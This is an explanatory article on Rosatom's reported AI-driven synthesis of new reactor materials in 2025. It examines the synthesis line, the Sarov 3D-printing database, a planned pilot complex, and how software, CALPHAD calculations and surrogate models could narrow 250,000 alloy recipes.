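# Rosatom's AI-driven automated synthesis of new materials

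## What did Rosatom report in May 2026?

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, runs the country's nuclear power stations, makes their fuel and builds reactors at home and abroad. Its institutes also develop metals for reactors. In 2025 Rosatom produced test samples of new materials by AI-driven automated synthesis, meaning that machines carried out most of the steps of making each sample and AI guided at least part of the work. Atomenergoprom, the holding company for Rosatom's civil nuclear businesses, reported the samples in its annual report for 2025. The report was out by 29 May 2026, when Interfax quoted it on a different subject in *Rosatom preliminarily confirms potential of lithium project in Mali* (2026).

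The claim establishes that samples exist and roughly how Rosatom made them, but not how good they are. To judge that, a metallurgist would want to know how many samples there were and how many different recipes they represented, since making twenty pieces of one alloy is a different achievement from making twenty alloys. She would also want to know which institute made them, on what equipment, and what sort of AI was involved. Most importantly, she would want to compare their measured properties with those of the steel that the new material might replace. Rosatom's other public statements from 2025 include some information about the equipment and the AI, which makes some interpretations of the claim more likely than others.

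### Rosatom and Atomenergoprom

Russia created Rosatom in 2007 as a "state corporation", a legal form with no shareholders and a federal law of its own. It includes the country's civil nuclear industry, nuclear weapons complex and nuclear icebreaker fleet. Its head, Alexei Likhachev, said 2025 revenue was more than 3 trillion rubles (very roughly $35 billion) in what www1.ru (2026) called the "open part" of the business, which presumably excludes defence work. Foreign revenue was $17.2 billion.

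Likhachev said about half of that open revenue came from more than a hundred lines of business that Rosatom had created in recent years. *Система публичной отчетности Госкорпорации «Росатом»* (Mamiy, 2024), a presentation on the corporation's public reporting, lists metallurgy, composite materials and additive technologies (3D printing) among Rosatom's activities, along with wind power, lithium and nuclear medicine. A programme for new materials can therefore both supply Rosatom's own reactors and give it products to sell. Rosatom tracks revenue from new products, which beat the 2025 plan by 26%, so it has a reason to tell outsiders about materials work at an early stage.

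Rosatom also has a reason to describe that work generously. It claims to account for nearly 90% of the world's investment in nuclear technology exports. *An uncertain future for Rosatom’s nuclear technology exports* (2026), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, disputes this picture of dominance. The dispute is a fair reason to examine words like "new" and "AI-driven" before relying on them, though it has no bearing on whether a laboratory made some pieces of metal.

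Atomenergoprom is a joint-stock company controlled by Rosatom. Its businesses cover the whole civil nuclear chain, from mining uranium to building power stations and generating electricity. Its subsidiaries include ARMZ, which mines uranium; TENEX, which sells enrichment services (raising the share of the uranium isotope that reactors burn); and TVEL, which makes fuel. *Atomenergoprom AO (Атомэнергопром АО) (Russia)*, a commercial company profile from EMIS, lists TVEL's share of the world fuel market as 17% and TENEX's share of the enrichment services market as 40%, but gives no date for either figure. Rosatom also has a weapons complex and icebreakers outside Atomenergoprom, so the name on the annual report doesn't show whether the samples came from a laboratory in Atomenergoprom or in another part of Rosatom.

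Atomenergoprom, a holding company, publishes the report that mentions laboratory samples because Russian law requires a joint-stock company to present an annual report to its shareholders' meeting. The meeting normally takes place in the first half of the following year, which explains the May timing. Atomenergoprom also borrows from the public. НРД's *Информационное сообщение по корпоративному действию № 973960* (2025), a notice from Russia's central securities depository, concerns the fifteenth interest payment on one of its bonds. Bondholders want to know whether the company can pay, what it is spending money on and what it expects to earn from later.

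Rosatom has also published a report under its own name. The edition on its performance in 2019 was aimed at a wider public, with chapters on safety, radioactive waste and the regions where the corporation works, and a "statement of public assurance" near the end.

The lithium passage that Interfax quoted shows how Atomenergoprom reports a project at an early stage. The company wrote that it had completed a year's programme of exploration at its site in Mali, and that preliminary results "confirm the geological potential of the licensed site". The two sentences give no tonnage or ore grade, so a geologist could not judge the deposit from them. Bondholders, who do not need to judge it, learn only that the project has passed a stage. They learn much the same from news that a materials programme has produced test samples. An auditor checks the accounts that go with an annual report, but nobody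 re-measures the alloys. A scientific paper with a table of compositions and test results would be a different kind of evidence.

### Stainless steel as an example

The steel in a kitchen sink illustrates most of the ideas that the claim depends on. It is usually about 18% chromium and 8% nickel by weight, with a little manganese, less than 0.1% carbon, and the rest iron. These proportions are the steel's composition.

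Alloying means adding measured amounts of other elements to a base metal, here iron, to change its properties. Chromium at the surface reacts with oxygen to form a film a few millionths of a millimetre thick, which keeps air and water away from the iron and grows back after a scratch. Below roughly 10.5% chromium, the film does not protect the metal reliably, and the steel rusts. Nickel changes how the iron atoms stack, which makes the metal tougher and easier to press into a bowl. Adding two or three percent molybdenum would help the steel withstand salt water.

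Additions also interact. If a welder heats this steel to about 600 °C for long enough, carbon combines with chromium along the boundaries between the metal's crystals. The metal beside those boundaries loses its chromium and can then corrode, even though the steel's overall composition has not changed. One remedy is to add a little titanium, which combines with the carbon before the chromium can. Russian metallurgists name the resulting steel 08Х18Н10Т, after its composition. The letters Х, Н and Т stand for chromium, nickel and titanium, and the numbers give about 0.08% carbon, 18% chromium and 10% nickel. Russia's pressurised-water reactors contain a good deal of this steel.

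A steel with added titanium counts as a new material, even though a metallurgist would recognise it as a close relative of the steel without titanium. Rosatom's samples could be variations of this kind or mixtures that nobody had made before.

It also shows why choosing a composition on a computer isn't enough, and someone still has to make the material. The same elements in the same proportions can produce a sound steel or one that corrodes along the boundaries between its crystals, depending on how it is heated and cooled.

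A structural material carries load or holds pressure. In a reactor, steel does this in the vessel, the pipes and often the cladding, the thin tube that separates the fuel from the coolant. The uranium in the fuel is there to release heat, so engineers choose it by different criteria.

A test sample is a small piece of material made to be measured. For a strength test, a technician typically machines a short bar with a narrow middle, clamps both ends and pulls until it breaks. Standards for common stainless steel require a yield strength of about 205 megapascals, the stress at which the metal starts to stretch permanently, and a breaking strength of about 515 megapascals. For a bar with a cross-section of one square centimetre, these correspond to loads of roughly two and five tonnes. Such results let a laboratory compare a new alloy with an old one, but they don't show the effects of years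 of heat, radiation and contact with coolant, so testing samples is an early step in bringing a reactor material into service.

Automated synthesis means making samples with machines that carry out most steps without a person. One of the first stainless steels was found the older way, by hand. Harry Brearley, a metallurgist in Sheffield, arrived at it in 1913 while looking for better gun barrels. He had melts of iron and chromium made one after another, and noticed that some of them resisted the acid he used to prepare specimens for the microscope. Each trial required a melt, a specimen and somebody's attention. Automation reduces the work each trial takes. Whether it also improves the choice of what to try depends on which steps use AI.

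### What "AI-driven automated synthesis" can mean

Rosatom had used a very similar phrase before the annual report, in a July 2025 press release on atommedia.online. The release described a production line for *автоматизированный синтез новых конструкционных материалов*, "automated synthesis of new structural materials", which Rosatom had first shown that February. This line is the obvious candidate for the equipment that made the samples, but the similar wording does not prove it. The word *синтез* is also imprecise. In chemistry it means building a substance from simpler ones, but for metals it could cover melting in a furnace, pressing and heating powder, or printing with a laser.

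"AI-driven" is vaguer still. It could mean only that software picked the compositions. For a new stainless steel, a program might compare thousands of recipes by their predicted strength and resistance to corrosion, then recommend 17% chromium, 11% nickel and 2% molybdenum. A technician could then make the steel in a traditional furnace. Rosatom certainly uses AI to choose materials. Alexey Dub, who directs its research programme on materials and technologies, told a forum in August 2025 that the search for one reactor material had covered about 250,000 options, as www1.ru (2025) reported. He spoke of AI in both the development and the synthesis of materials, but his example was about selection. In December 2026, RIA Novosti's *ИИ нашел лучшие материалы для реактора энергоблока, о котором говорил Путин* (2026) also described selection, crediting AI with finding the best materials for BREST-OD-300,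 the lead-cooled reactor that Rosatom is building in Siberia. Finding a material in this sense means picking it from a set of candidates, which can be done without making anything.

The phrase could instead refer mainly to the machines. A metallurgist would enter a recipe, and the equipment would weigh the powders, melt them and produce a finished piece. This doesn't strictly require AI, because a machine can work through a fixed list of recipes. If AI were used at this stage, it might adjust settings such as laser power or cooling speed, and "AI-driven" would then refer to how well the equipment is controlled. The system would produce more samples per week with less variation between them, but people would still come up with the recipes.

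The most ambitious reading is a closed loop, in which a model predicts which composition will do well, machines make and test it, and the result guides the next choice without a person in between. Suppose the loop starts from the steel in the sink and looks for better resistance to salt water. It makes a sample, measures how quickly pits form in the surface, adds a little molybdenum and tries again. If the pitting slows but the metal turns brittle, the next recipe has to allow for both results. After thirty rounds, the model has measurements from the range of compositions where they are needed, which a list drawn up in advance would probably not have provided. However, the loop can only use tests that a machine can finish quickly. A hardness test takes minutes, but measuring slow deformation under load at high temperature can take thousands of hours, which is too long to repeat every round.

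The same handful of samples would be evidence of different things under each of these readings. If software chose the compositions, the samples test its predictions. If the machines were the new part, the main measures are how many usable pieces they made and how similar those pieces were. If the system was a closed loop, the main measure is whether later samples were better than earlier ones.

Rosatom's own timetable suggests that its 2025 samples did not come from a closed loop. In the July press release, Rosatom was still planning to connect the synthesis line to a database of material properties, which would let it make and then test up to ten compositions a day. The pilot complex, which is to join Rosatom's computer search to automated synthesis, was scheduled to launch in 2026. If the search and synthesis were still separate in 2025, the samples most likely came from a looser arrangement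 in which software narrowed the candidates, people decided which to make, and machines did much of the synthesis. Rosatom may have run a small closed loop on a laboratory bench before building a larger one, but the timetable makes that less likely.

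## What has Rosatom built, and when?

Rosatom has announced three parts of its automated materials programme since February 2025: the synthesis line, a database of material properties, and the pilot complex. The database is finished. The line existed in some form by February 2025, though Rosatom has said very little about it. The complex was still a plan in late September 2026, and Rosatom does not appear to have announced its launch by early December.

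The programme's aims predate its equipment. According to www1.ru's *Rosatom Creates New Materials for Space Nuclear Power Units* (2024), the programme's director, Alexey Dub, told a chemistry congress in October 2024 that traditional materials would not stay structurally stable under the loads in new kinds of reactor. He wanted heat-resistant materials for space reactors and metal-oxide composites for the next generation of ground-based reactors. Rosatom planned to start production in the mid-2030s, which is soon by the standards of reactor materials. A month later, Dub said he wanted to develop materials faster, partly with digital tools and partly with faster tests, and argued for a national database of materials, according to www1.ru's *Rosatom to Test Radiation Material Characteristics 32 Times Faster* (2024).

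### The synthesis line at the February 2025 forum

Rosatom first showed the line for making new alloys at the Future Technologies Forum in Moscow, an annual exhibition and conference that it helps to organise. The theme that year was "New Materials and Chemistry", and the organisers expected about 2,000 participants from 20 countries, according to Rosatom's *«Росатом» выступит соорганизатором Форума будущих технологий* (2025).

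It is much less clear what visitors saw. The date of the first showing comes from one clause in a July press release about a database of material properties for 3D printing, *Ученые «Росатома» разработали единую базу данных свойств материалов для 3D-печати* (2025). Rosatom wrote that its scientists had developed the line and first "presented" it at the forum. The Russian word could refer to a working installation, a scale model or a film.

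Rosatom Newsletter's *21st Century Technologies* (2025), Rosatom's own account of its stand, describes exhibits including a live rabbit with a laboratory-grown blood vessel in its leg, a lithium-ion cell, a carbon-fibre polyhedron and a glass container of beryllium shavings. It doesn't mention the synthesis line. The article covers highlights, so the line may still have been there, but at a forum about new materials, it would probably have mentioned a machine making new alloys in front of visitors. A model or a presentation seems more likely. Rosatom does exhibit models of large equipment. It reported showing President Vladimir Putin a mock-up of a planned molten salt reactor at the 2026 forum. A model on the stand would be compatible with a working line in a laboratory elsewhere.

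Rosatom did not name the institute that built the line either. It could plausibly be one in Rosatom's science division, whose work includes new structural materials. The division has 13 research institutes and companies, including Luch and Giredmet, which specialises in rare metals. But Rosatom also has metallurgists in its fuel business and its weapons complex. In the July release, Rosatom credited the database to its institute in Sarov but called the line another development by "Rosatom scientists", which is weak evidence that a different institute built the line.

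After the forum, Putin gave the government a list of instructions, two of which relate to this work. Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin orders key nuclear tech developments* reports that he asked the government, the Russian Academy of Sciences and Rosatom to propose a single cross-industry digital database of the properties of high-tech materials by 1 June. He also asked for proposals for a national centre for additive technologies by 1 September 2025. The first instruction closely resembles what Dub had argued for the previous November. Both instructions asked for proposals, so they don't show that anything had been built yet.

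### The Sarov database

On 29 July 2025 Rosatom announced that its institute in Sarov had completed a database of the properties of Russian materials. Sarov's main institute, VNIIEF, designs nuclear weapons, so at least one important part of the materials programme probably comes from outside Atomenergoprom.

The database focuses on selective laser melting, a form of 3D printing in which a laser melts metal powder layer by layer. It covers more than 60 characteristics, including properties of the starting powder, such as its composition, and how a technician made the piece, treated it afterwards and checked its quality. It also contains test results and standard printing procedures. Engineers can compare printed parts with conventional ones because the database includes steels and alloys made by traditional methods.

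Rosatom has said that the database covers sixty characteristics, but not how many materials it covers. The number of materials matters for AI because a statistical model that has to predict the strength of an alloy nobody has made would learn more from a few facts about each of several thousand alloys than from sixty facts about each of thirty. The smaller set would still serve a designer choosing a metal for a turbine blade well.

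Rosatom seems to have intended the database mainly for designers. It expects the database to make choosing materials for complicated metal parts three to five times faster, and Dub said that specialists at different institutes would no longer need to repeat one another's calculations and studies. That benefit is believable, but it comes from choosing among existing materials, not discovering new ones.

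While compiling the data, Rosatom's scientists found that the main mechanical properties of printed materials were as good as or better than those of conventionally made ones, and varied less between samples. Rosatom gave no figures for either result. The smaller variation, if it also holds for new alloys, would be especially useful for automated synthesis because it would make recipes easier to compare. Suppose a sample from one recipe breaks at 600 megapascals and a sample from another breaks at 630. The second recipe is probably stronger if repeated samples of the same recipe typically differ by 5 megapascals, but the comparison means very little if they typically differ by 50.

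A synthesis line needs a database like this because a printer needs laser and powder settings as well as a composition. Poor settings leave pores that weaken the sample, whatever it is made of. If the line had to make an unfamiliar steel with extra molybdenum, the database could supply the settings that worked for the most similar steel on record, so the operators would start close to good settings and waste fewer samples.

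Once the sample had been tested, the database could be used again to check whether the new steel was better than existing ones, and the result could be added as a new entry for a model to learn from. Dub said that Rosatom planned to keep adding data. Rosatom has not described the connection between the line and the database in this much detail, so these uses are inferred from what such a connection would require. The pairing also suggests that the line prints at least some of its samples, since laser settings would be of little use for making samples in a furnace.

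### Ten compositions a day

Rosatom expects the line and the database together to produce up to 10 "unique" compositions a day. It mentions nuclear and fusion reactors, spacecraft and medical implants as possible uses.

The figure is therefore a count of recipes rather than copies. It is a forecast of what the combined system could do at its best. Because it doesn't record what the line did in 2025, multiplying it by the number of working days would not give a sound estimate of how many samples Atomenergoprom was reporting.

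The daily rate also seems to apply to making the materials. Rosatom said testing would come afterwards but did not say how long it would take. At ten new materials a day, a backlog would soon build up for the slower tests.

Ten compositions a day is a useful rate but not an astonishing one, since a technician with a small arc furnace can melt several thumb-sized buttons of alloy in a day. A machine's advantage would be keeping up the pace for months and recording exactly what it did each time. Even then, the line could not replace a computer search. Working 300 days a year, it would make 3,000 compositions, so it would need more than 80 years to make the roughly 250,000 options in Rosatom's computer search for one reactor material.

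### AI in carbon fibre production

In August 2025 Dub said that Rosatom had used AI to tune the process on a pilot production line for carbon fibre, and that the finished fibre had become more consistent, www1.ru reported.

Manufacturers usually make carbon fibre from polyacrylonitrile, a plastic similar to the acrylic in jumpers. They pull thin threads of it through a series of ovens, first in air at 200 to 300 °C and then without oxygen at more than 1,000 °C, until the threads are almost pure carbon. The fibre's strength depends on the oven temperatures and on the speed and tension of the thread. Rosatom makes the plastic itself and has exhibited fibre with a tensile strength of 5.5 gigapascals, according to Rosatom Newsletter. That is about ten times the strength of ordinary stainless steel.

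Dub said only that AI had optimised "technological parameters", presumably some of the temperatures, speeds and tensions. According to a later report, iXBT's *ИИ поставили на службу ядерной энергетике в России* (2026), the strength varied less along the length of the fibre, and production became more efficient. Neither report gives a figure for the improvement.

Dub also said that the change made it possible to build much lighter structures. This is possible even if the fibre didn't become stronger on average, because engineers have to design for its weak stretches. Suppose a fibre has an average strength of 5.5 gigapascals, but its weak stretches fail at 4.5. If better control of the ovens raises the weak stretches to 5.0 and leaves the average unchanged, the same load needs about 10% less fibre.

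The fibre result is the clearest example Rosatom has given of AI improving how a material is made, but it is limited evidence about alloys, where the task is harder. A fibre line makes kilometres of nearly the same product, and its sensors can supply a steady stream of measurements for a model to learn from, whereas a laboratory looking for a new steel changes the material each time and may get only one or two measurements from each attempt. Rosatom's composites business, which makes carbon-fibre and glass-fibre plastics, has 17 factories in 13 regions, according to Rosatom Newsletter's *All-In for Sustainable Future*, so even a small saving could be valuable if it carried over from the pilot line.

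### The pilot complex

On 27 September 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT, relaying the state news agency TASS, reported that Rosatom planned to launch its pilot complex before the end of the year. The complex is supposed to calculate promising compositions, predict their properties and make samples for testing itself. Rosatom expects to develop structural materials several times faster with it.

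iXBT called the arrangement a closed cycle, but the steps it listed stop at a sample that is ready to be tested, with no mention of the result guiding the next recipe. The complex may well include that step. The report also said that much of the sequence from calculation to laboratory test would need no manual work, and "much of" leaves room for people to run some of the tests or approve the next recipe.

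Rosatom had about three months left to meet its target date. The day after the iXBT report, Likhachev met Putin and told him about "platforms" for developing new materials that save money and time. RIA Novosti quoted him but mentioned no particular installation. On 2 December Evgeny Abakumov, Rosatom's deputy head for science and strategy, described how AI had helped to choose a reactor alloy. He said that a laboratory had checked the composition and that the material still needed much more research. RIA Novosti published a few sentences from a longer interview with him that morning, and they did not mention the complex. The launch had probably not happened by then, since a newly launched complex would have been relevant to his subject, but he may have mentioned it elsewhere in the interview.

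### How Rosatom could have made samples in 2025

There are at least three possible explanations for how samples were made in 2025 even though the complex is due to launch in 2026.

The simplest explanation is that the synthesis line made the samples. Rosatom had already developed the line by February 2025, and in July it described connecting the line to the database as a future step. On this account, the complex is the line, or a larger version of it, connected to the database and the search software, and 2026 is the date for the connection. The line could have made samples throughout 2025 while people transferred the recipes from one system to the other.

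Alternatively, the samples may have come from trial runs of the complex. Engineers usually test a new installation in parts for months before its official launch, and testing a machine that makes alloys means making alloys. If so, some of the samples might have been made more to test the equipment than to find a better material. A furnace or printer intended for the complex could easily have been working in 2025, but the software and the machines were probably not yet working together, since iXBT still described that as the next stage in September 2026.

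The samples might also have been pieces of the alloy that Rosatom's software chose for BREST-OD-300 and the planned VVER-SKD reactor. The timing fits, since Dub was already talking about that search in August 2025, and Rosatom later made the alloy and tested it in a laboratory. But iXBT described this work as a computer search followed by laboratory checks, and presented automated synthesis as the next step. If these were the samples in the annual report, calling their synthesis "automated" would be an overstatement. Atomenergoprom also wrote of "materials" in the plural, while this was a single alloy.

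The synthesis line is the best explanation because it requires only equipment that Rosatom had already announced, and it fits the description of automated synthesis better than ordinary laboratory work does. Trial runs are harder to rule out, partly because the line and the complex may share machines.

### Who pays for the work, and why

Rosatom paid for the Sarov database through its common research plan (ЕОТП in Russian), which funds research and development with a practical use in the nuclear industry. The plan is run by Science and Innovations, a Rosatom institution where Dub is first deputy director. Regular outside participants include the Kurchatov Institute (Russia's main state centre for nuclear research), institutes of the Academy of Sciences and several universities.

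Rosatom has not said who paid for the synthesis line. The most likely source is the common plan, which Rosatom said in 2026 covers most of the science division's research. None of these announcements includes a budget for the line, the database or the complex, so it's hard to tell whether this is a major investment or a modest, well-publicized laboratory project.

The plan pushes researchers towards products. Alexander Golubev, the director of Science and Innovations, said in August 2026 that for new lines of business his organisation considers market demand and a project's economics from the start. RIA Novosti reported that he wanted customers, designers, production staff and market analysts to help set the requirements before applied research begins. This may explain why Rosatom mentioned implants and spacecraft when it announced a database from a nuclear institute, since an alloy that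 only one type of reactor can use has few buyers.

The Russian state has its own programme, the national project "New Materials and Chemistry", which is meant to support research and help new products reach the market. Likhachev said in January 2025 that the Kurchatov Institute is responsible for fundamental and applied research, and Rosatom for industrial production of composites and of rare and rare-earth metals. Carbon fibre falls within Rosatom's share, but a line for discovering structural alloys does not, which is another reason to think that Rosatom pays for the line from the common plan. The national project still helps by making new materials a government priority, and Likhachev has an interest in showing Putin progress on such priorities.

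Likhachev and Rosatom, in its July release, both gave independence from foreign suppliers as a reason for the work. Likhachev used the official phrase "technological sovereignty", and Rosatom wrote that it needed its own 3D-printing technology to keep its business stable. More than 30 organisations in the Russian nuclear industry already use 3D printing. Rosatom now makes its own printers, software and metal powders, according to Rosatom Newsletter.

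In 2018 the United States sanctioned the company that makes the wings of Russia's MC-21 airliner, and the company then lost its supply of American and Japanese carbon-fibre materials. Rosatom's composites business helped develop the Russian replacement. Sanctions imposed since 2022 have made foreign equipment and materials much harder to obtain across Russian industry.

Changing suppliers means a lot of work for metallurgists, even when the new product is nominally the same. Two steel powders with the same main ingredients can differ in grain size and oxygen content, and a printer that makes sound parts from one may make porous parts from the other. Engineers who switch to a Russian powder therefore can't rely on a foreign manufacturer's data and have to print and test the material again. A database of Russian materials saves the next team from repeating this work.

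Rosatom also wants to make materials for customers outside Russia. At the 2025 forum Kirill Komarov, its first deputy head for corporate development and international business, said that nobody could create competitive materials by concentrating on the domestic market. By that standard, a new Russian alloy must not only replace an import but also be good enough for foreign customers to choose it over the alternatives.

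## How can software choose one alloy out of 250,000?

In the example Rosatom's managers mention most, software compared about 250,000 alloying variants and picked a composition in weeks. A laboratory then made the alloy and measured its properties.

Comparing 250,000 alloy recipes on a computer is easier than predicting their properties well enough that the top-ranked recipe really is one of the best.

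### Rosatom's search for a reactor alloy

Alexey Dub seems to have given the first public account, in August 2025. According to www1.ru's report of it, the alloy was for a "fast" supercritical-pressure reactor, and AI selected the best option in two weeks. A fast reactor runs on neutrons that have not been slowed down. At supercritical pressure, above about 22 megapascals (MPa), water does not boil but changes smoothly from a dense fluid to a thin one as it heats up. The description fits VVER-SKD, a planned Russian reactor cooled by such water.

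In December 2026, Evgeny Abakumov told RIA Novosti that the search covered the same number of variants but was for two reactors, VVER-SKD and the lead-cooled BREST-OD-300. He said it took "weeks, not years". iXBT had named the same two reactors in September.

These accounts probably describe the same search, since two searches would be unlikely to cover the same number of variants. Dub may have mentioned only one of the reactors, or Rosatom may have realised later that the alloy could suit both. The choice of reactor matters because the two coolants attack steel differently. Molten lead dissolves nickel, so designers of lead-cooled reactors often prefer low-nickel steels. Supercritical water oxidises the surface, and researchers have considered high-nickel alloys for that environment. Abakumov spoke of a single "optimal composition", which would have to be a compromise if it were meant for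 both reactors.

One plausible compromise is a steel with about 12% chromium and very little nickel. Margolin, Sorokin and colleagues, including Dub, cite their earlier experiments on the cracking of such a steel in supercritical water, and the cladding steel planned for BREST-OD-300 has a similar chromium content. The alloy family is only a guess, because Rosatom has not said which elements the new alloy contains. An alloy found in 2025 came too late for the main structure of BREST-OD-300, which Rosatom has been building since 2021, but it could still be used in replaceable parts, such as cladding, or in a later reactor.

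A single computer working through 250,000 variants in the reported two weeks would have about five seconds for each. A trained statistical model needs far less time than that, and five seconds is often enough for a thermodynamic calculation. Calculating an alloy's properties from quantum mechanics can occupy many processors for hours, so Rosatom almost certainly didn't do that for every variant. The reported speed doesn't require an unusual computer or kind of AI.

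"Weeks, not years" also needs interpretation, because no metallurgist would have made and tested all 250,000 alloys. Traditionally, she would use experience to choose a few dozen and improve them over several years. It would be useful to compare the best alloy from that process with the best one from the software, but Rosatom has not published such a comparison. Dub's two weeks also seem to cover only the selection, not the time spent collecting data and building the models.

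### Where a number like 250,000 comes from

Rosatom has not said how it arrived at its total, but a simple grid gives something very close. Suppose a metallurgist starts from iron and wants to vary five added elements. She tries chromium from 9% to 14.5% in steps of half a percent, which makes 12 levels. She gives silicon, molybdenum and tungsten 12 levels each, from zero to 2.2%, and vanadium 12 levels from zero to 0.55%. The number of possible recipes is

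12 × 12 × 12 × 12 × 12 = 12⁵ = 248,832.

Six elements, each at one of eight levels, would give 262,144 recipes. This is an illustration, not Rosatom's grid. A program could also draw recipes at random without a grid.

Steels have about ten significant components, according to the slides *Искусственный интеллект в теоретическом материаловедении* ("Artificial intelligence in theoretical materials science") by V. V. Dremov of VNIITF, Rosatom's weapons institute in Snezhinsk. Ten elements at 12 levels each would give about 62 billion recipes. A search of 250,000 would cover about one in 250,000 of those.

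People therefore do a lot of the choosing before the software starts. They pick the base metal, the elements to vary, and the range and step size for each. If the best steel contains 3% tungsten and the grid stops at 2.2%, the search can't find it.

### Setting the targets

The next step is to turn "a good steel for this reactor" into numbers. A metallurgist might require a yield strength of at least 300 MPa at 600 °C, enough chromium to resist corrosion, and almost no cobalt, which becomes strongly radioactive in a reactor.

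Another Russian steel, with no known connection to the 250,000-variant search, gives an idea of real targets. TsNIITMASH, a Rosatom institute, developed it for BR-1200, a larger lead-cooled reactor planned as a successor to BREST-OD-300. In Nuclear Engineering International's *New steel developed for BR-1200*, Sergey Logashov, who directs materials science at the institute, said that it had used computer modelling. He listed resistance to radiation and corrosion, stability up to 600 °C, and better long-term strength than EP302, the steel that engineers already use in contact with liquid metal. The last is a particularly useful target because it sets a specific steel to beat.

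Targets usually conflict. Adding more of a strengthening element can make a steel brittle, so the strongest recipe is rarely the toughest. One approach is to look for the best trade-offs, meaning recipes that can't be made stronger without becoming less tough. Engineers call this set the Pareto front. *Machine Learning-Based Multi-Objective Composition Optimization of High-Nitrogen Austenitic Stainless Steels* (2025) applies this general kind of multi-objective optimisation to stainless steel.

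The alternative is to set a minimum for each property and accept any recipe that meets them all. *Good Enough is Better* (Maguire, Hardcastle and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches and favours this one. That seems right for a reactor steel. An engineer who needs a strength of 300 MPa gains little from 400, but can't use a steel that falls even slightly short on corrosion resistance, however strong it is. This approach may leave hundreds of acceptable compositions and no single "optimal" one, unless Rosatom also had some way of weighing one property against another.

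### Calculating which phases form

A steel often contains several phases, which are regions of metal that each have their own crystal structure and composition. Some phases are harmful. The sigma phase, a hard compound of iron and chromium, can make a tough steel brittle, so a search should reject recipes in which a lot of it would form.

Metallurgists predict phases with a method called CALPHAD, short for "calculation of phase diagrams". It relies on the Gibbs energy, a quantity that reaches its minimum when a material at constant temperature and pressure has settled completely. The program calculates this energy for each possible arrangement of the atoms and looks for the lowest total. For two elements A and B mixed in one phase, the simplest useful formula is

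G = x_A G_A + x_B G_B + RT(x_A ln x_A + x_B ln x_B) + L x_A x_B.

Here x_A and x_B are the shares of the two elements, G_A and G_B are their energies when pure, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. The logarithmic term is always negative and favours mixing, more strongly as the metal gets hotter. L measures how the two elements interact. A positive L means mixing them requires energy.

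Suppose L is 20,000 joules per mole and the temperature is 1,000 kelvin. Compared with keeping the pure elements apart, mixing equal parts of A and B evenly changes the energy by 5,000 − 5,763, or about −760 joules per mole. If the metal instead splits into two phases, one with 17% of A and the other with 83%, the change is about −970. The program predicts two phases because their energy is lower. At 1,300 kelvin the mixing term is strong enough to keep the metal in one phase.

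High-chromium steels become brittle when held near 475 °C for long periods, because chromium-rich regions form in the metal. A program that calculates which phases form at a reactor's working temperature can reject many such alloys before anyone makes them.

CALPHAD is especially useful for new alloys. Researchers fit terms like L to measurements on combinations of two or three elements, and the program combines those terms to make predictions for a steel with eight or ten elements, even if nobody has made that steel before. The predictions become less certain the further the recipe is from the measured combinations.

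A project at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Joint Institute for High Temperatures (JIHT) is an example of this step in Russian nuclear research. According to JIHT's *Результаты по 2 этапу (заключительному) выполнения работ в рамках Соглашения № 075-15-2019-1899*, the project aimed to develop a scientific way of choosing the best starting compositions, which is very close to Rosatom's problem. The researchers used Thermo-Calc, a commercial CALPHAD program, to calculate the phases for combinations of two, three and four components. They studied alloys of iron with 20% nickel and 5% to 20% chromium, and also included aluminium, molybdenum, tungsten, niobium, vanadium, carbon and nitrogen. They supplemented these results with quantum-mechanical calculations on iron-chromium alloys.

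A standard CALPHAD calculation describes a material that has had unlimited time to settle, but real steels often haven't settled. Metallurgists cool many of them quickly to prevent it, and radiation keeps moving atoms out of place for as long as the reactor runs. CALPHAD also doesn't give a steel's strength by itself, since strength depends on factors such as crystal size as well as on the phases.

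### Predicting strength from known alloys

Researchers usually predict strength with a surrogate model, a fast statistical model trained to estimate a property from an alloy's composition. The simplest type finds the known alloys most similar to the new one and averages their values for that property. If the three closest steels have yield strengths of 480, 500 and 520 MPa, the prediction is 500 MPa. JIHT's researchers compared this method with linear regression, random forests, neural networks and support vector regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts alloys by criteria such as whether they contain more than 11% chromium.

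Rosatom does not appear to have published a description of the model it uses in its own search. The closest public example comes from VNIIA, a Rosatom institute in Moscow, and MIPT, a Moscow university. In August 2025, www1.ru's *Innovative Alloys for Nuclear Power Plants Created at MIPT Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that the two institutions had built a system for designing steels for reactor vessels and other nuclear equipment. Its database covered 294 grades of steel, with more than 4,000 sets of properties and heat treatments. The system also used data on the steels' microstructure, the pattern of crystals and phases visible under a microscope.

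The program proposed five new compositions with predicted long-term strength, impact toughness and yield strength better than those of existing steels. The researchers made the steels, and tests confirmed their potential. This was probably not the search that Dub described, since it was for different equipment and produced five compositions. But it shows that a Rosatom institute had the necessary tools at the time and had tested some predictions in the laboratory.

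The 4,000 sets come to about 14 for each grade, and many presumably describe the same steel after different heat treatments. If researchers set aside a random tenth of the records to test a model, nearly every steel in the test will also be in the training data, so the model will do well by recognising steels. To measure its accuracy on new alloys, they need to set aside whole grades.

A model can also learn to correct a physical calculation, which often takes less data than learning to predict strength directly. *Autonomous Multi-objective Alloy Design through Simulation-guided Optimization* (2025) describes one such system, AutoMAT. A CALPHAD-based calculation first estimates an alloy's yield strength. A second model, trained on alloys from handbooks, then predicts the difference between the calculated and measured strengths, which the program adds to the estimate. If the calculation gives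 460 MPa, and similar alloys have turned out about 40 MPa stronger than calculated, the corrected estimate is 500 MPa.

AutoMAT then keeps proposing small changes to the recipe to raise its score. The score rose by 42% in one search, for a strong and light alloy, and by 86% in another. These scores are the program's own predictions, so the gains mainly show that the search works, not how much better the metal became.

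Machine learning can also speed up physics calculations. Researchers at MIPT and Skoltech, another Moscow university, used it to search for alloys that would take too long to model directly. Skoltech's *268 new alloys* (2025) explains that without such a shortcut, scientists have to guess which compositions are promising and may miss good ones. The search produced a list of candidates for laboratories to try.

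Dremov expects the two approaches to merge. In the abstract of his talk, he called physical modelling slow but accurate, and models trained on databases fast but not very accurate. He proposes using physical modelling to fill the gaps in the databases. The idea was familiar in Russian nuclear research well before 2025. *Design of materials for nuclear energy applications* (Abrikosov, Son and colleagues, 2020) reviewed quantum-mechanical calculations and AI as tools for the same task.

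### Discarding and ranking

With these tools, the program can work through the 248,832 recipes in the example. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the least computation. Checking the limits on cost and on elements that become radioactive takes almost no calculation. CALPHAD can then remove the recipes with harmful phases, and the surrogate model can remove those that are too weak. If each of these four tests rejected 80% of the recipes that reached it, about 400 would remain.

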